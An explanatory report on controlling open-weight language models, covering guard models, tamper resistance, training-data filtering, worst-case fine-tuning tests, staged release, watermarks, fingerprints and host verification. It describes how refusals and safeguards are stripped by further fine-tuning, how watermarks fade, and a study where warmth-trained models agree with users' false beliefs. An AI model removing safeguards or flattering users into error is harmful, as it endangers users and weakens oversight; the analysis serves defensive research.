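A guard model is separate from the main model, so it can block a harmful reply that the main model failed to refuse. Meta built Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise a standard list of hazards. IBM's Granite Guardian also identifies the type of risk it has found. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text to be checked, so a toy company could forbid talk of matches without training a model.

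The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable, but still considers them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as parts that makers can build into products. A maker can leave the guard out if it wants its bear to discuss knives or doesn't care whether it does. On a phone, memory is another reason to leave it out, since Llama Guard 3 needs about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, as much as a chatbot of the same size.

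Moderation tools miss harmful text and also flag harmless text. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran three of them on 100 harmful instructions, and the tools flagged 17%, 4% and 6%. Newer tools may do far better. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions, after which it answered safety questions with single letters. Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

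The measured size of a change can depend on who judges it. For the compressed Qwen2.5-3B in the stress test, the estimated increase in harmful replies was 6.2 points with a general-purpose model as judge, 11.0 with Llama Guard, and 19.4 from Kaya's own reading of a sample. The last figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 6 to 33 points, but it suggests that the automatic judge missed many harmful replies.

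A guard with a low error rate can still annoy users. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 90% of the harmful replies but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it would correctly block 90, miss 10 and wrongly block 999. More than nine in ten of the blocked replies would be harmless. A maker that receives complaints about the wrongly blocked replies may well loosen the guard.

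### A companion trained to be warm

Suppose a company wants to build a companion chatbot on Llama-3.1-8B, a model that Meta tuned for safety. At first, Meta's tuning determines both how the model talks and what it refuses. The company starts with a system prompt asking for warmth, finds that the effect wears off, and decides to fine-tune the model.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to give warmer replies. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations, rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its content, and trained the models on the results for two passes.

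The refusals Meta trained into its models would probably survive further training for warmth. The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A company that checked only refusals would conclude its training had done no harm.

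However, the warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average across four sets of questions and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When users mentioned feeling sad, the gap widened to 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree when a user stated a false belief. These are serious faults in a companion, whose users may well be lonely and looking for advice.

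The company asked for a kinder tone and unintentionally got a model less willing to correct people, even though the rewritten replies were supposed to keep their content. To check that the warmth was responsible, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, brief replies. Those models' error rates were at most 3 percentage points higher than the originals', and sometimes far lower. The damage therefore came from the warm style, which the company had chosen.

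The company could go back to the system prompt. When the researchers asked for warmth that way, the increase in errors was smaller and less consistent, though it reached 14 points when users stated false beliefs. The choice of method also affects which characters are safe. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared characters set by a system prompt with characters imposed by altering the model's internal calculations as it runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safety ranking of the characters reversed between the two methods. Fine-tuning is a third method, so safety tests of a character in a system prompt may not hold after the company trains it into the weights. The warm training examples were harmless. A companion that plays a jealous vampire would need training on different replies, and might lose more of the refusals Meta trained into the model.

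Next the company compresses the model's weights to 4 bits each so that it can run on phones. The compressed model may refuse more or fewer requests than the version the company tested, and nobody can predict which from the file size. If the company launches the product in Spanish, it relies on Meta's Spanish safety tuning, which the warmth training has altered, even though that training was probably in English.

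Finally, the company might install a guard, which could, for example, block instructions for self-harm even if the companion's own refusal had failed. The guard would be much less likely to catch the companion agreeing with a sad user's mistaken belief about a medicine if the reply sounded mild and contained nothing on the guard's list. To address that, the company would have to test for false agreement and change its training examples.

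By launch, Meta's choices would mainly affect what the model knows and whether it refuses openly harmful requests, and only tests of the finished app could confirm the refusals. The company building the app would have set the tone and the blocking rules. It would also have made the companion less willing to disagree, perhaps without noticing.

### When the maker's version is better

The default behaviour a developer gives its model isn't always the safest or most useful for a product. Vikhr-Instruct, one of the published models that Han and Takahashi tested, scored 6.2 points better than Meta's version on harmful requests and 11.6 points better on cyber misuse. But it scored 5.4 points lower on general knowledge and reasoning, so some of the improvement might come from the model being less able to help with any request.

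Another model, trained for programming, scored 12.6 points better at accepting harmless requests that look dangerous. This helps programmers who ask, for example, how to kill a process. The same model scored 3.1 points worse on harmful requests, which its maker might reasonably accept in a tool for professionals but not in a toy. Meta had to choose one balance for every product built on its model, whereas each product maker can choose for its own users.

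Qi and colleagues argue that a company fine-tuning a model to tutor schoolchildren, for example, must invest as much in safety as the original developer did. Few small companies could match Meta's budget, but a maker of children's toys has an easier task in one respect, because its bear can refuse to discuss whole subjects that a general-purpose model has to be able to discuss with adults.

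## Control over modification: safeguards built in before release

Once others have the weights, the original developer can't stop them from weakening or removing the model's safety tuning. Before release, the developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, train the model to resist later changes, or test how harmful a modified version could be and delay release if necessary.

### Measuring tamper resistance

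Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard in the weights survives deliberate attempts to train or edit it away. Researchers measure it by how much effort a modifier must spend before the safeguard fails. They count effort in training steps (each step is one small adjustment of the weights), in tokens of training text, or in computing time and money. The safeguard has failed when the modified model reaches some agreed score τ on a test of whatever the safeguard was supposed to prevent. If C(a) is the cost of an attempt a, and S(a(θ)) is the model's score after that attempt, then

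tamper resistance of θ = the smallest C(a) for which S(a(θ)) ≥ τ

Testers cannot try every way to defeat a safeguard, so a test can only show that the safeguard is no harder to defeat than the easiest attempt that worked. If none worked, someone else may still succeed with less effort a week later.

Ordinary safety tuning is weak by this measure, because people can easily remove a downloaded model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from earlier research that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" to a model and leaves its underlying abilities intact. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the "safety gap", which is how much a model's dangerous abilities increase when its safeguards are removed. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger, presumably because the refusals in larger models hide greater abilities.

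Ordinary users can download a copy of a model from which someone else has removed the safeguards, so those safeguards have to withstand the most capable people willing to share a modified copy.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether a safeguard lasts longer if the model never learns the dangerous knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from all the text, while for others they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

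The researchers' filter has two stages. A program searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selects which of the others to remove. The filter used less than 1% of the computing that training took. For most of the training text, the researchers skipped the second stage as a precaution and removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4% of the total.

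The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous subjects. Anyone could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the second test.

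The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained substantially resistant. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps, so this was an improvement of more than ten times. Filtering also didn't seem to reduce general ability, since the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

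However, these models were small and deliberately undertrained, and the researchers never turned them into chatbots. Dropping a twelfth of the training text might affect a commercial model in ways that such tests miss.

Ten thousand steps is also not much in absolute terms. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They are more hopeful that the cost of suitable text will be an obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to gather. But they leave open how good that material would have to be.

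Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models used the abstracts well, so a product that can search the web could look up what its model never learned. The researchers argue that the model adds little in that case, because a person could run the same search. That seems right for finding a fact but less so for understanding it, which is why people ask chatbots about things they could look up.

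A second kind of safeguard, circuit breaking, partly makes up for this weakness. It trains a finished model so that dangerous subjects disrupt its internal calculations, and models trained this way did badly on the questions even when given the answer. Combining it with filtering worked better than using either alone, but every combination failed when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied the information. They also tried teaching models false biology, which didn't help and often improved the models' scores on real biology.

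Removing only part of the training text on a subject may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered harmful material from the training data of gpt-oss and also cut several collections of biology text by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that the resulting model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this cut. A model can evidently learn a subject from half the documents, so a developer probably has to remove nearly all of them to prevent this.

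### Training a model to resist further training

A developer has to filter its data before the main training run, which is expensive to repeat. A safeguard added to a finished model would be much more convenient. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes one of the best-known attempts to build one, both for making a model refuse harmful requests and for restricting its knowledge about weapons.

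Their training works on two levels. On the inner level, the developer plays the part of a modifier and trains a copy of the model towards the forbidden behaviour. On the outer level, it adjusts the original weights so that this training achieves as little as possible, while the model stays good at everything else. In symbols, it looks for the θ that minimises

average of H(a(θ)) over all a in A, plus λ × L(θ)

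Here A is the set of modifications the developer simulates, H(a(θ)) is how much forbidden behaviour the model shows after modification a, L(θ) is how badly the unmodified model does at ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much the ordinary tasks count. The method looks for weights that still behave well after somebody has tried to change them, whereas ordinary safety tuning makes the weights behave well as released.

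Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that theirs was the first method to be "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". That might not be enough, because the formula protects the model against modifications in A, and perhaps similar ones, but someone can modify the model in a way the developer never simulated.

Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi and Wei's team found that the method resisted further training poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Tse and colleagues cite the same paper for the broader warning that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. A safeguard's inventor normally chooses the attacks used to test it, and if those are too weak, the tests overstate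 its resistance.

Newer defences have the same problem. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences which had kept harmful replies below 10% let through 16% to 96% under a wider range of tests. The defences rely on a modifier having to teach the model harmful material, but the model already learned much of it during its main training.

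Filtering avoids that problem for the knowledge it removes. Tse and colleagues report that "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, has tended to obscure the knowledge instead. They also mention research on training methods that concentrate chosen abilities in separate parts of a model, so that the developer can leave those parts out of the release. So far researchers have shown this only in small models. If it worked for large ones, a developer could keep the complete version on its own servers and publish a less dangerous one.

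### Testing the worst case before release

Safeguards may not last, so a developer can test what its model could do without them. In July 2025, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found little public evidence that leading open-weight developers did so (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*). Meta, for example, generally published no figures for dangerous capabilities in its evaluations of Llama.

OpenAI published such a test the following month, along with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined a modifier who had technical expertise and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. As such a modifier might, they trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not release the altered weights.

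The altered model almost never refused. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, and every model failed completely in simulated computer networks unless the testers gave it hints.

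OpenAI had placed o3 below the level it calls "High", at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology but would not advance it much. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues tested their own employer's product, but their test was much more demanding than asking the released model harmful questions and counting the refusals. Their results probably err in both directions. They did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they used fairly little data and simple tools, and a more inventive team might have got more out of the model.

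Thinking Machines, an American AI company, followed a similar procedure in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that refusals are not a durable safeguard. Thinking Machines made versions of both models that complied with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and cybersecurity. These versions were comparable to open models that people could already download, so the company released the originals.

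### Holding back the weights of GLM-5.3

A developer that is unhappy with its test results can delay releasing the weights, give them only to selected people or refuse to publish them. Thinking Machines suggests opening API access in stages, first to vetted users and then to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. It also sells a service called Tinker, which would satisfy many product makers. Customers can fine-tune a model while the company keeps the weights and the control that comes with hosting them.

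Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company had trained the model to find security flaws in software, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's cyber abilities grew faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.AI said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Customers could also use the model through Z.AI's subscriptions and API before the weights came out, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the release of the weights on Hugging Face to 28 August.

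The two-week delay could have helped in two ways. Z.AI could improve the model's safety training, though the improvement would last only as long as nobody removed it. Its partners could also use the model to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers got the same tool, and those repairs would remain even if someone changed the model's weights. Z.AI claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. Two weeks is a short time to repair that many, and plenty of organisations take longer than that to install an available fix.

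The model card contains no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders can't easily judge what the two weeks achieved. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, but their framework is partly Z.AI's work.

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence but changed the licence for GLM-5.3. The new licence requires some companies that sell access to models, and whose revenue is above a certain level, to pass a security review by Z.AI, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. This gives Z.AI some control over large hosts, though the licence may be hard to enforce. Z.AI had also published a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence before the larger model's weights were out.

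Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release. Hugging Face's page for the model has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month, including automatic requests. It has also listed 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones.

GLM-5.3 also shows how a worst-case test can go out of date. Z.AI built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. That training more than doubled its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Wallace and colleagues had found that further training hardly improved gpt-oss at such work. The models and methods differ, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer can test a model's limits only with the training methods available at the time, and other people can later apply better methods to the published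 weights.

### What one more release adds

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both defended publication by comparing their models with others that were already available. This is the marginal-risk argument, for which Tse and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A release is to blame only for harm that would not have happened without it.
2. People can already download models that are about as capable, and nobody can withdraw those.
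3. Someone who wants to do harm therefore gains little from one more.

The argument is strong because a developer that withholds a model no better than five others on Hugging Face loses the benefits of openness and prevents very little harm. Those benefits can include security. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after leading American models had refused to help.

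Much depends on what the developer compares its model with, as Z.AI's own test results show.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Public from 28 August | Closed |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.3 was almost no better than Anthropic's closed Fable 5 at finding flaws and was well behind at exploiting them. It beat Kimi K3, which people could already download, by 4.5 points at finding flaws and 22.2 points at exploiting them. The comparison with Kimi K3 seems more relevant because Anthropic can monitor how customers use Fable 5 and close their accounts, so attackers can't necessarily use that model freely.

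An independent test supports this. In July, according to DeepLearning.AI, the American and British AI safety institutes found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 therefore looked much less alarming than its critics feared, but its weak result also left GLM-5.3 more room to add something new. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing closed model, but his warning may still be correct.

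The best reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small additions accumulate. Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new open model may score at most ε points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best existing one. If the best score is now b, then after n releases it can be as high as

b + n × ε

With ε at 3 points, ten releases could raise the score by 30 points without anyone breaking the rule, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and suspend a release that would cross a fixed limit.

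A fixed limit stops risk from accumulating only if every developer observes it. Once one developer exceeds it, the others can truthfully say that their own models would add little risk. The marginal-risk argument may therefore be a reasonable guide for a company deciding whether to release a model but still be a poor rule for the industry.

### How much this helps with consumer harms

Most of this research concerns people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. A child using a talking toy isn't trying to modify its model, and the company that does modify it usually wants a friendlier character. For such products, a safeguard mainly has to survive ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering does this well. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on Wikipedia text, the models gained no dangerous biology knowledge, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A toy company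 could probably fine-tune a filtered model without bringing that knowledge back, but few parents worry about a toy teaching virology.

Filtering seems much less suited to controlling how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that had removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety tuning, some of the resulting models were easier to trick into harmful replies than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on any particular document.

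If they are right, filtering probably won't prevent manipulation or sexual content involving minors. This is an inference, since the experiments tested neither. A companion that flatters lonely users into staying online needs only to understand people and write persuasively, which its maker wants it to do anyway. Even if developers keep abuse material out of training data, as they should, a model might still produce sexual content about minors by drawing on general abilities it learned from other text.

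Much of the harmful information FoloToy's bear gave was common knowledge, such as how to light a match. Nobody could filter every mention of matches and knives from a model's training data, and an adult who asks how to light a match should get an answer. The answer was harmful because it came from a toy, whose user should be presumed to be a small child. The marginal-risk argument has little relevance here, because the child was not looking for a model that would explain matches, so it makes no difference that other models would have done so.

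A delay before release would help toy buyers less than it helps software maintainers. Z.AI's partners could use the two weeks to repair software flaws, but they have no equivalent way to fix a child's trust in a toy bear. The time would be useful if the developer used it to run tests that product makers could learn from.

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines had an outside company, Handshake AI, test how the model dealt with child safety, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. But it tested its altered versions of the model only on weapons and cybersecurity. If it had also fine-tuned Inkling into an ordinary companion character and repeated Handshake AI's tests, a toy company would have had some idea of how much of the model's good behaviour would remain after similar fine-tuning.

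## Control after release: tracing copies, withdrawing files and issuing updates

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still try to recognise the model in other companies' products, take down published copies and issue corrected versions. These measures may help it see how others use the model, or forbid, stop or change a particular use, but it lacks a host's logs and ability to shut the model off.

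### Recognising a model by its fingerprint

A fingerprint is a trait that people can use to recognise a model's descendants. When a descendant's files are public, its weights can serve as the fingerprint, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Suppose three of the original weights are 0.31, −0.12 and 0.58. A fine-tuned copy might have 0.32, −0.12 and 0.57 in the same places, while a model that another company trained from scratch might have −0.44, 0.27 and 0.05. Three weights could match by luck, but a match across a model's billions of weights could not be a coincidence. A developer can compare files on Hugging Face this way even if the uploader never named the original model.

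Outsiders can't see the weights of the model in a toy or companion app, so they can only examine its replies. Before release, a developer can train its model to give a peculiar answer to a secret phrase. If it later suspects an app of using the model, it can enter the phrase and check for that answer. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), a pilot study of such implanted fingerprints, reports that they persisted even after extensive fine-tuning. A genuine copy might still fail the test, for instance if the app's guard model blocks the phrase.

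Patterns that nobody planted in a model's writing can also help identify it. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 799 open-ended prompts from eight models, each from a different family, and trained a simple classifier to identify which model wrote each reply. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Word choice provided most of the evidence. Even after another model paraphrased every reply and a program removed the formatting and punctuation, the classifier was right 56% of the time.

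Closely related models are harder to tell apart. When the classifier had to choose between two Llama models, it was right for 61% to 72% of replies, compared with 50% for guessing. But a developer can ask a product many questions and use the majority verdict. If the classifier is right about each reply 61% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority verdict on 101 replies will be right about 99% of the time.

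But the classifier always picks one of the eight models on its list, so it would misattribute a product built on any other model. It might also misidentify the parent of a model trained to play a character. Modarres and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on mathematics, and a companion trained to talk like a vampire would probably sound much less like its parent than those did.

### How to detect a watermark

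A watermark is a hidden statistical signal deliberately added to text. In the best-known method, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest before generating each token, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. In text that has nothing to do with the watermark, each token is then green with a probability of one half, like a coin landing heads. If a reply of 16 tokens contains 14 green ones, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is 137 in 65,536, or about 1 in 480. For longer texts, the detector calculates

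z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary that is green. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the bottom line is the typical size of chance variation. With 14 green tokens out of 16, z is (14 − 8)/2 = 3. With 65 out of 100, it is (65 − 50)/5, which is also 3. A long reply therefore needs a much smaller excess of green tokens to look equally suspicious. If the detector raises an alarm whenever z exceeds about 2.33, it will wrongly flag roughly 1% of unmarked texts.

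Text length matters for detecting watermarks in consumer products because toys and smart glasses tend to give short answers. In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) detected their own watermark, which uses a different score, in 96% of 200-token texts but only 41% of 50-token texts.

The usual kind of watermarking doesn't work for downloaded models because it adjusts the output probabilities after the model has calculated them, and anyone who runs the weights can skip that step. Tse and colleagues therefore list the lack of enforceable labels on generated content among the risks of open-weight release. The developer has to build the watermark into the weights, and it has to survive the changes product makers make to the model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability to survive changes durability.

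Developers can build a watermark into the weights in several ways. One is to train a model on watermarked text until, by itself, it generates more green tokens than chance would produce. GaussMark adds small random numbers, known only to the developer, to some of the weights, and its detector measures how well a text fits those numbers. MarkTune starts from GaussMark and trains the model further, using the detector's score as a reward. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters the model's last layer so that the meaning of the preceding text determines which of several green lists is used.

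The table shows how often detectors recognised watermarked text before and after others' typical changes to a model.

| Watermark | Tested by | False alarms allowed | Before | Change to the model | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list learned in training | Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 99% | 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% |
| GaussMark | Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 99% | The same | 29% |
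| GaussMark, at a stronger setting | Zhao and colleagues | 1% | 97% | 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 73% |
| MarkTune | Zhao and colleagues | 1% | 96% | Compression to 8 bits | 75% |
| MarkTune | Zhao and colleagues | 1% | 96% | Merging with the unmarked original | 58% |
| OpenStamp, on news text | Bakshi and colleagues | 1% | 99.8% | Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 100% |
| OpenStamp, on answers to instructions | Bakshi and colleagues | 1% | Not given | The same | 70% |

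Gloaguen and colleagues tested five watermarks on Llama-2-7B and found that detection rates were between 10% and 29% after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text. The detectors also flagged 5% of unmarked texts, so the weakest watermark was almost undetectable. Compression did little harm to any of the five, so MarkTune's loss at 8 bits looks like a weakness of that method. When fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, MarkTune faded no faster than competing watermarks and was still substantially detectable after 1,500 steps. Zhao and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning on the finished MarkTune model.

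A watermark is more durable if the model is trained on more watermarked text, but the improvement requires much more computation. Gloaguen and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on about 9 billion watermarked tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 57% to 63%, compared with 47% for models trained on the usual amount.

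Fine-tuning may weaken a watermark most in the kind of text that a consumer product writes, which would make the product harder to trace. OpenStamp's watermark remained perfectly detectable in news text after fine-tuning but was weaker in answers to instructions, the kind of text that the fine-tuning had covered. Gloaguen and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models on mathematics. A company that fine-tunes a companion trains it on chat, and chat is all that an outsider can get from the finished app.

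OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the unmarked weights secret, because its detector compares how probable a text is under the marked and unmarked versions of the model. A developer therefore can't add it to a model whose original weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not a formal statistical test, so no single false-alarm rate holds for every kind of text. The green-token count does have such a rate, which would be useful in a dispute.

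### What a match proves

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 companion apps, 20 of which run on its model. If its detector finds 70% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 14 apps correctly and about 10 wrongly. A single match is therefore reason to investigate an app further, but not enough to accuse its maker. Testing more text from the 24 flagged apps would remove most of the false matches.

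Even a correct match doesn't prove that a product contains the developer's weights. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked copy of Llama-2-7B to imitate a watermarked one, and the detector recognised 92% of the imitator's texts, compared with 98% of the original's. An app maker using such an imitator could truthfully say that it had never downloaded the watermarked model. This defence might not help under a licence such as Llama's, which also has a rule for models trained on Llama's outputs.

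A watermark match also doesn't show who produced the text. Everyone who downloads the same file gets the same watermark, so a shocking message with Meta's watermark might have come from a toy, or from someone running the weights at home who wanted to embarrass the toy's maker. Separate keys don't work for a public download, but before a public release a developer could give each selected partner a copy with its own key. The developer could then probably trace a leaked copy to one partner, because when Zhao and colleagues checked one model's texts against ten wrong keys, the rate of false matches stayed between 0.8% and 1.4%.

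The failure to find a match proves even less, since ordinary fine-tuning may have removed the signal.

Tracing mainly helps a developer find out that an app uses its model. The licence still determines whether the developer can forbid that use, and identifying the model doesn't stop the app from working.

### Taking files down

A developer can delete a model's files from its own page at any time. If Z.AI found a serious fault in GLM-5.3, it could remove the model from its Hugging Face account the same day, but the compressed and fine-tuned versions that other people had published on the site would remain.

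To get other people's derivatives removed, the developer has to persuade either their makers or the repository. A permissive licence gives the developer little help because it already allows the makers to share their versions, but a repository can still remove files that break its own rules. The developer also has to find the derivatives. A search by tag would miss those whose makers hadn't named the original. Comparing the weights would find many more, but would require checking a great many files.

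Removing a model's files from a repository can stop some uses immediately, because some programs download the model whenever they start on a new machine. Careful product makers keep their own copies and are unaffected. Removal therefore most reliably affects people who hadn't yet downloaded the model and those who set up their software carelessly, and neither group is likely to include the worst offenders.

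### Google and Gemma

On 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, complaining that the company's Gemma model had produced fabricated accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, as Whitwam (2025) reports in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*. Google was vague about the reason, though the timing suggests that the letter prompted the removal.

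Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions, and it removed the easiest way for the public to question the model. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers kept their access through the API. A company could still have built a chatbot on Gemma and let the public ask it about senators.

It is uncertain whether Google ever interrupted downloads of the weights. The following summer, Hugging Face ranked Gemma second among models that people run locally, so any interruption did the family little lasting harm. Newer versions may account for some of that use, however.

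*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), a reply from Blackburn's office, disputes Google's claim that removing the model from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. She has a point, since the same weights would keep making the same kind of mistake wherever else they ran. But the removal still helped, because someone who asks a question on a website is more likely to take the answer for fact than a programmer who has installed the model and read its documentation.

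Google also argued that large language models unavoidably make up such claims, and Blackburn rejected that argument too. If Google is right, publishing a corrected Gemma would not have solved the problem, and product makers would have to stop the model from answering questions about real people or check its answers against a reliable source.

### Corrected versions and the hosts that run them

When a fault can be corrected, the developer can publish new weights alongside the old ones or in their place, but it cannot make anyone install them. Its best chance of changing products quickly is through hosting providers, because one host may serve thousands of product makers and can change all their products at once by replacing the weights.

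Sometimes the fault lies in how a host runs the model. Moonshot AI found that customers chose hosts for speed and price and could overlook differences in accuracy. In *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it published a test of how well other companies' hosted copies match its own on tool calls, in which a model asks another program to do something, such as look up the weather. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends a host the same prompts Moonshot has already put to its own service, then compares when the host's copy makes a tool call and whether the call is correctly formatted.

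In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on this test when run on Moonshot's own service and 1,984 on a second version of that service. The copy hosted by Fireworks AI, later Cursor's host, made 1,703. All the calls were in the correct format. The test allows for some randomness in the answers, but a difference of 255 calls is much larger than the 26 between Moonshot's two services. A product maker that tried Kimi at Moonshot and then moved to Fireworks might have found that its assistant looked things up less often, even though both companies sold the model under the same name.

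Such differences can arise even when the weights are the same. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to make Kimi K2 perform as well on vLLM as on Moonshot's service. It directs readers to updated files for two Kimi models and gives the identifier of each update. A host that downloaded the files before the update would have to download them again. A product maker can ask its host for the identifier to find out which version of the files the host is using, since the model's name alone doesn't show this.

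Moonshot broadened the test when it released Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says the company learned "the hard way" that releasing a model is only half the work. With the new version, Moonshot publishes its own scores on mathematics and image-reading tests, including 91.0 on OCRBench, which measures how well a model reads text in pictures. Customers can run the same tests on a host and see how far its scores fall below Moonshot's.

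These tests show a developer something about how others run its model, and publishing the results gives hosts a reason to fix their mistakes. The tests don't reveal customers' conversations. They also check accuracy, so a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests could pass. Because the prompts are public, a dishonest host could recognise them and send them to a better copy.

A developer can give hosts an incentive to cooperate. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 exempts companies from displaying the model's name if they use Moonshot's "certified inference partners". Certification could give Moonshot considerable influence over hosts that want those customers, since Moonshot can set conditions and withdraw the status from a host that ignores them. This influence wouldn't extend to hosts that don't need certification or companies that run the weights themselves.

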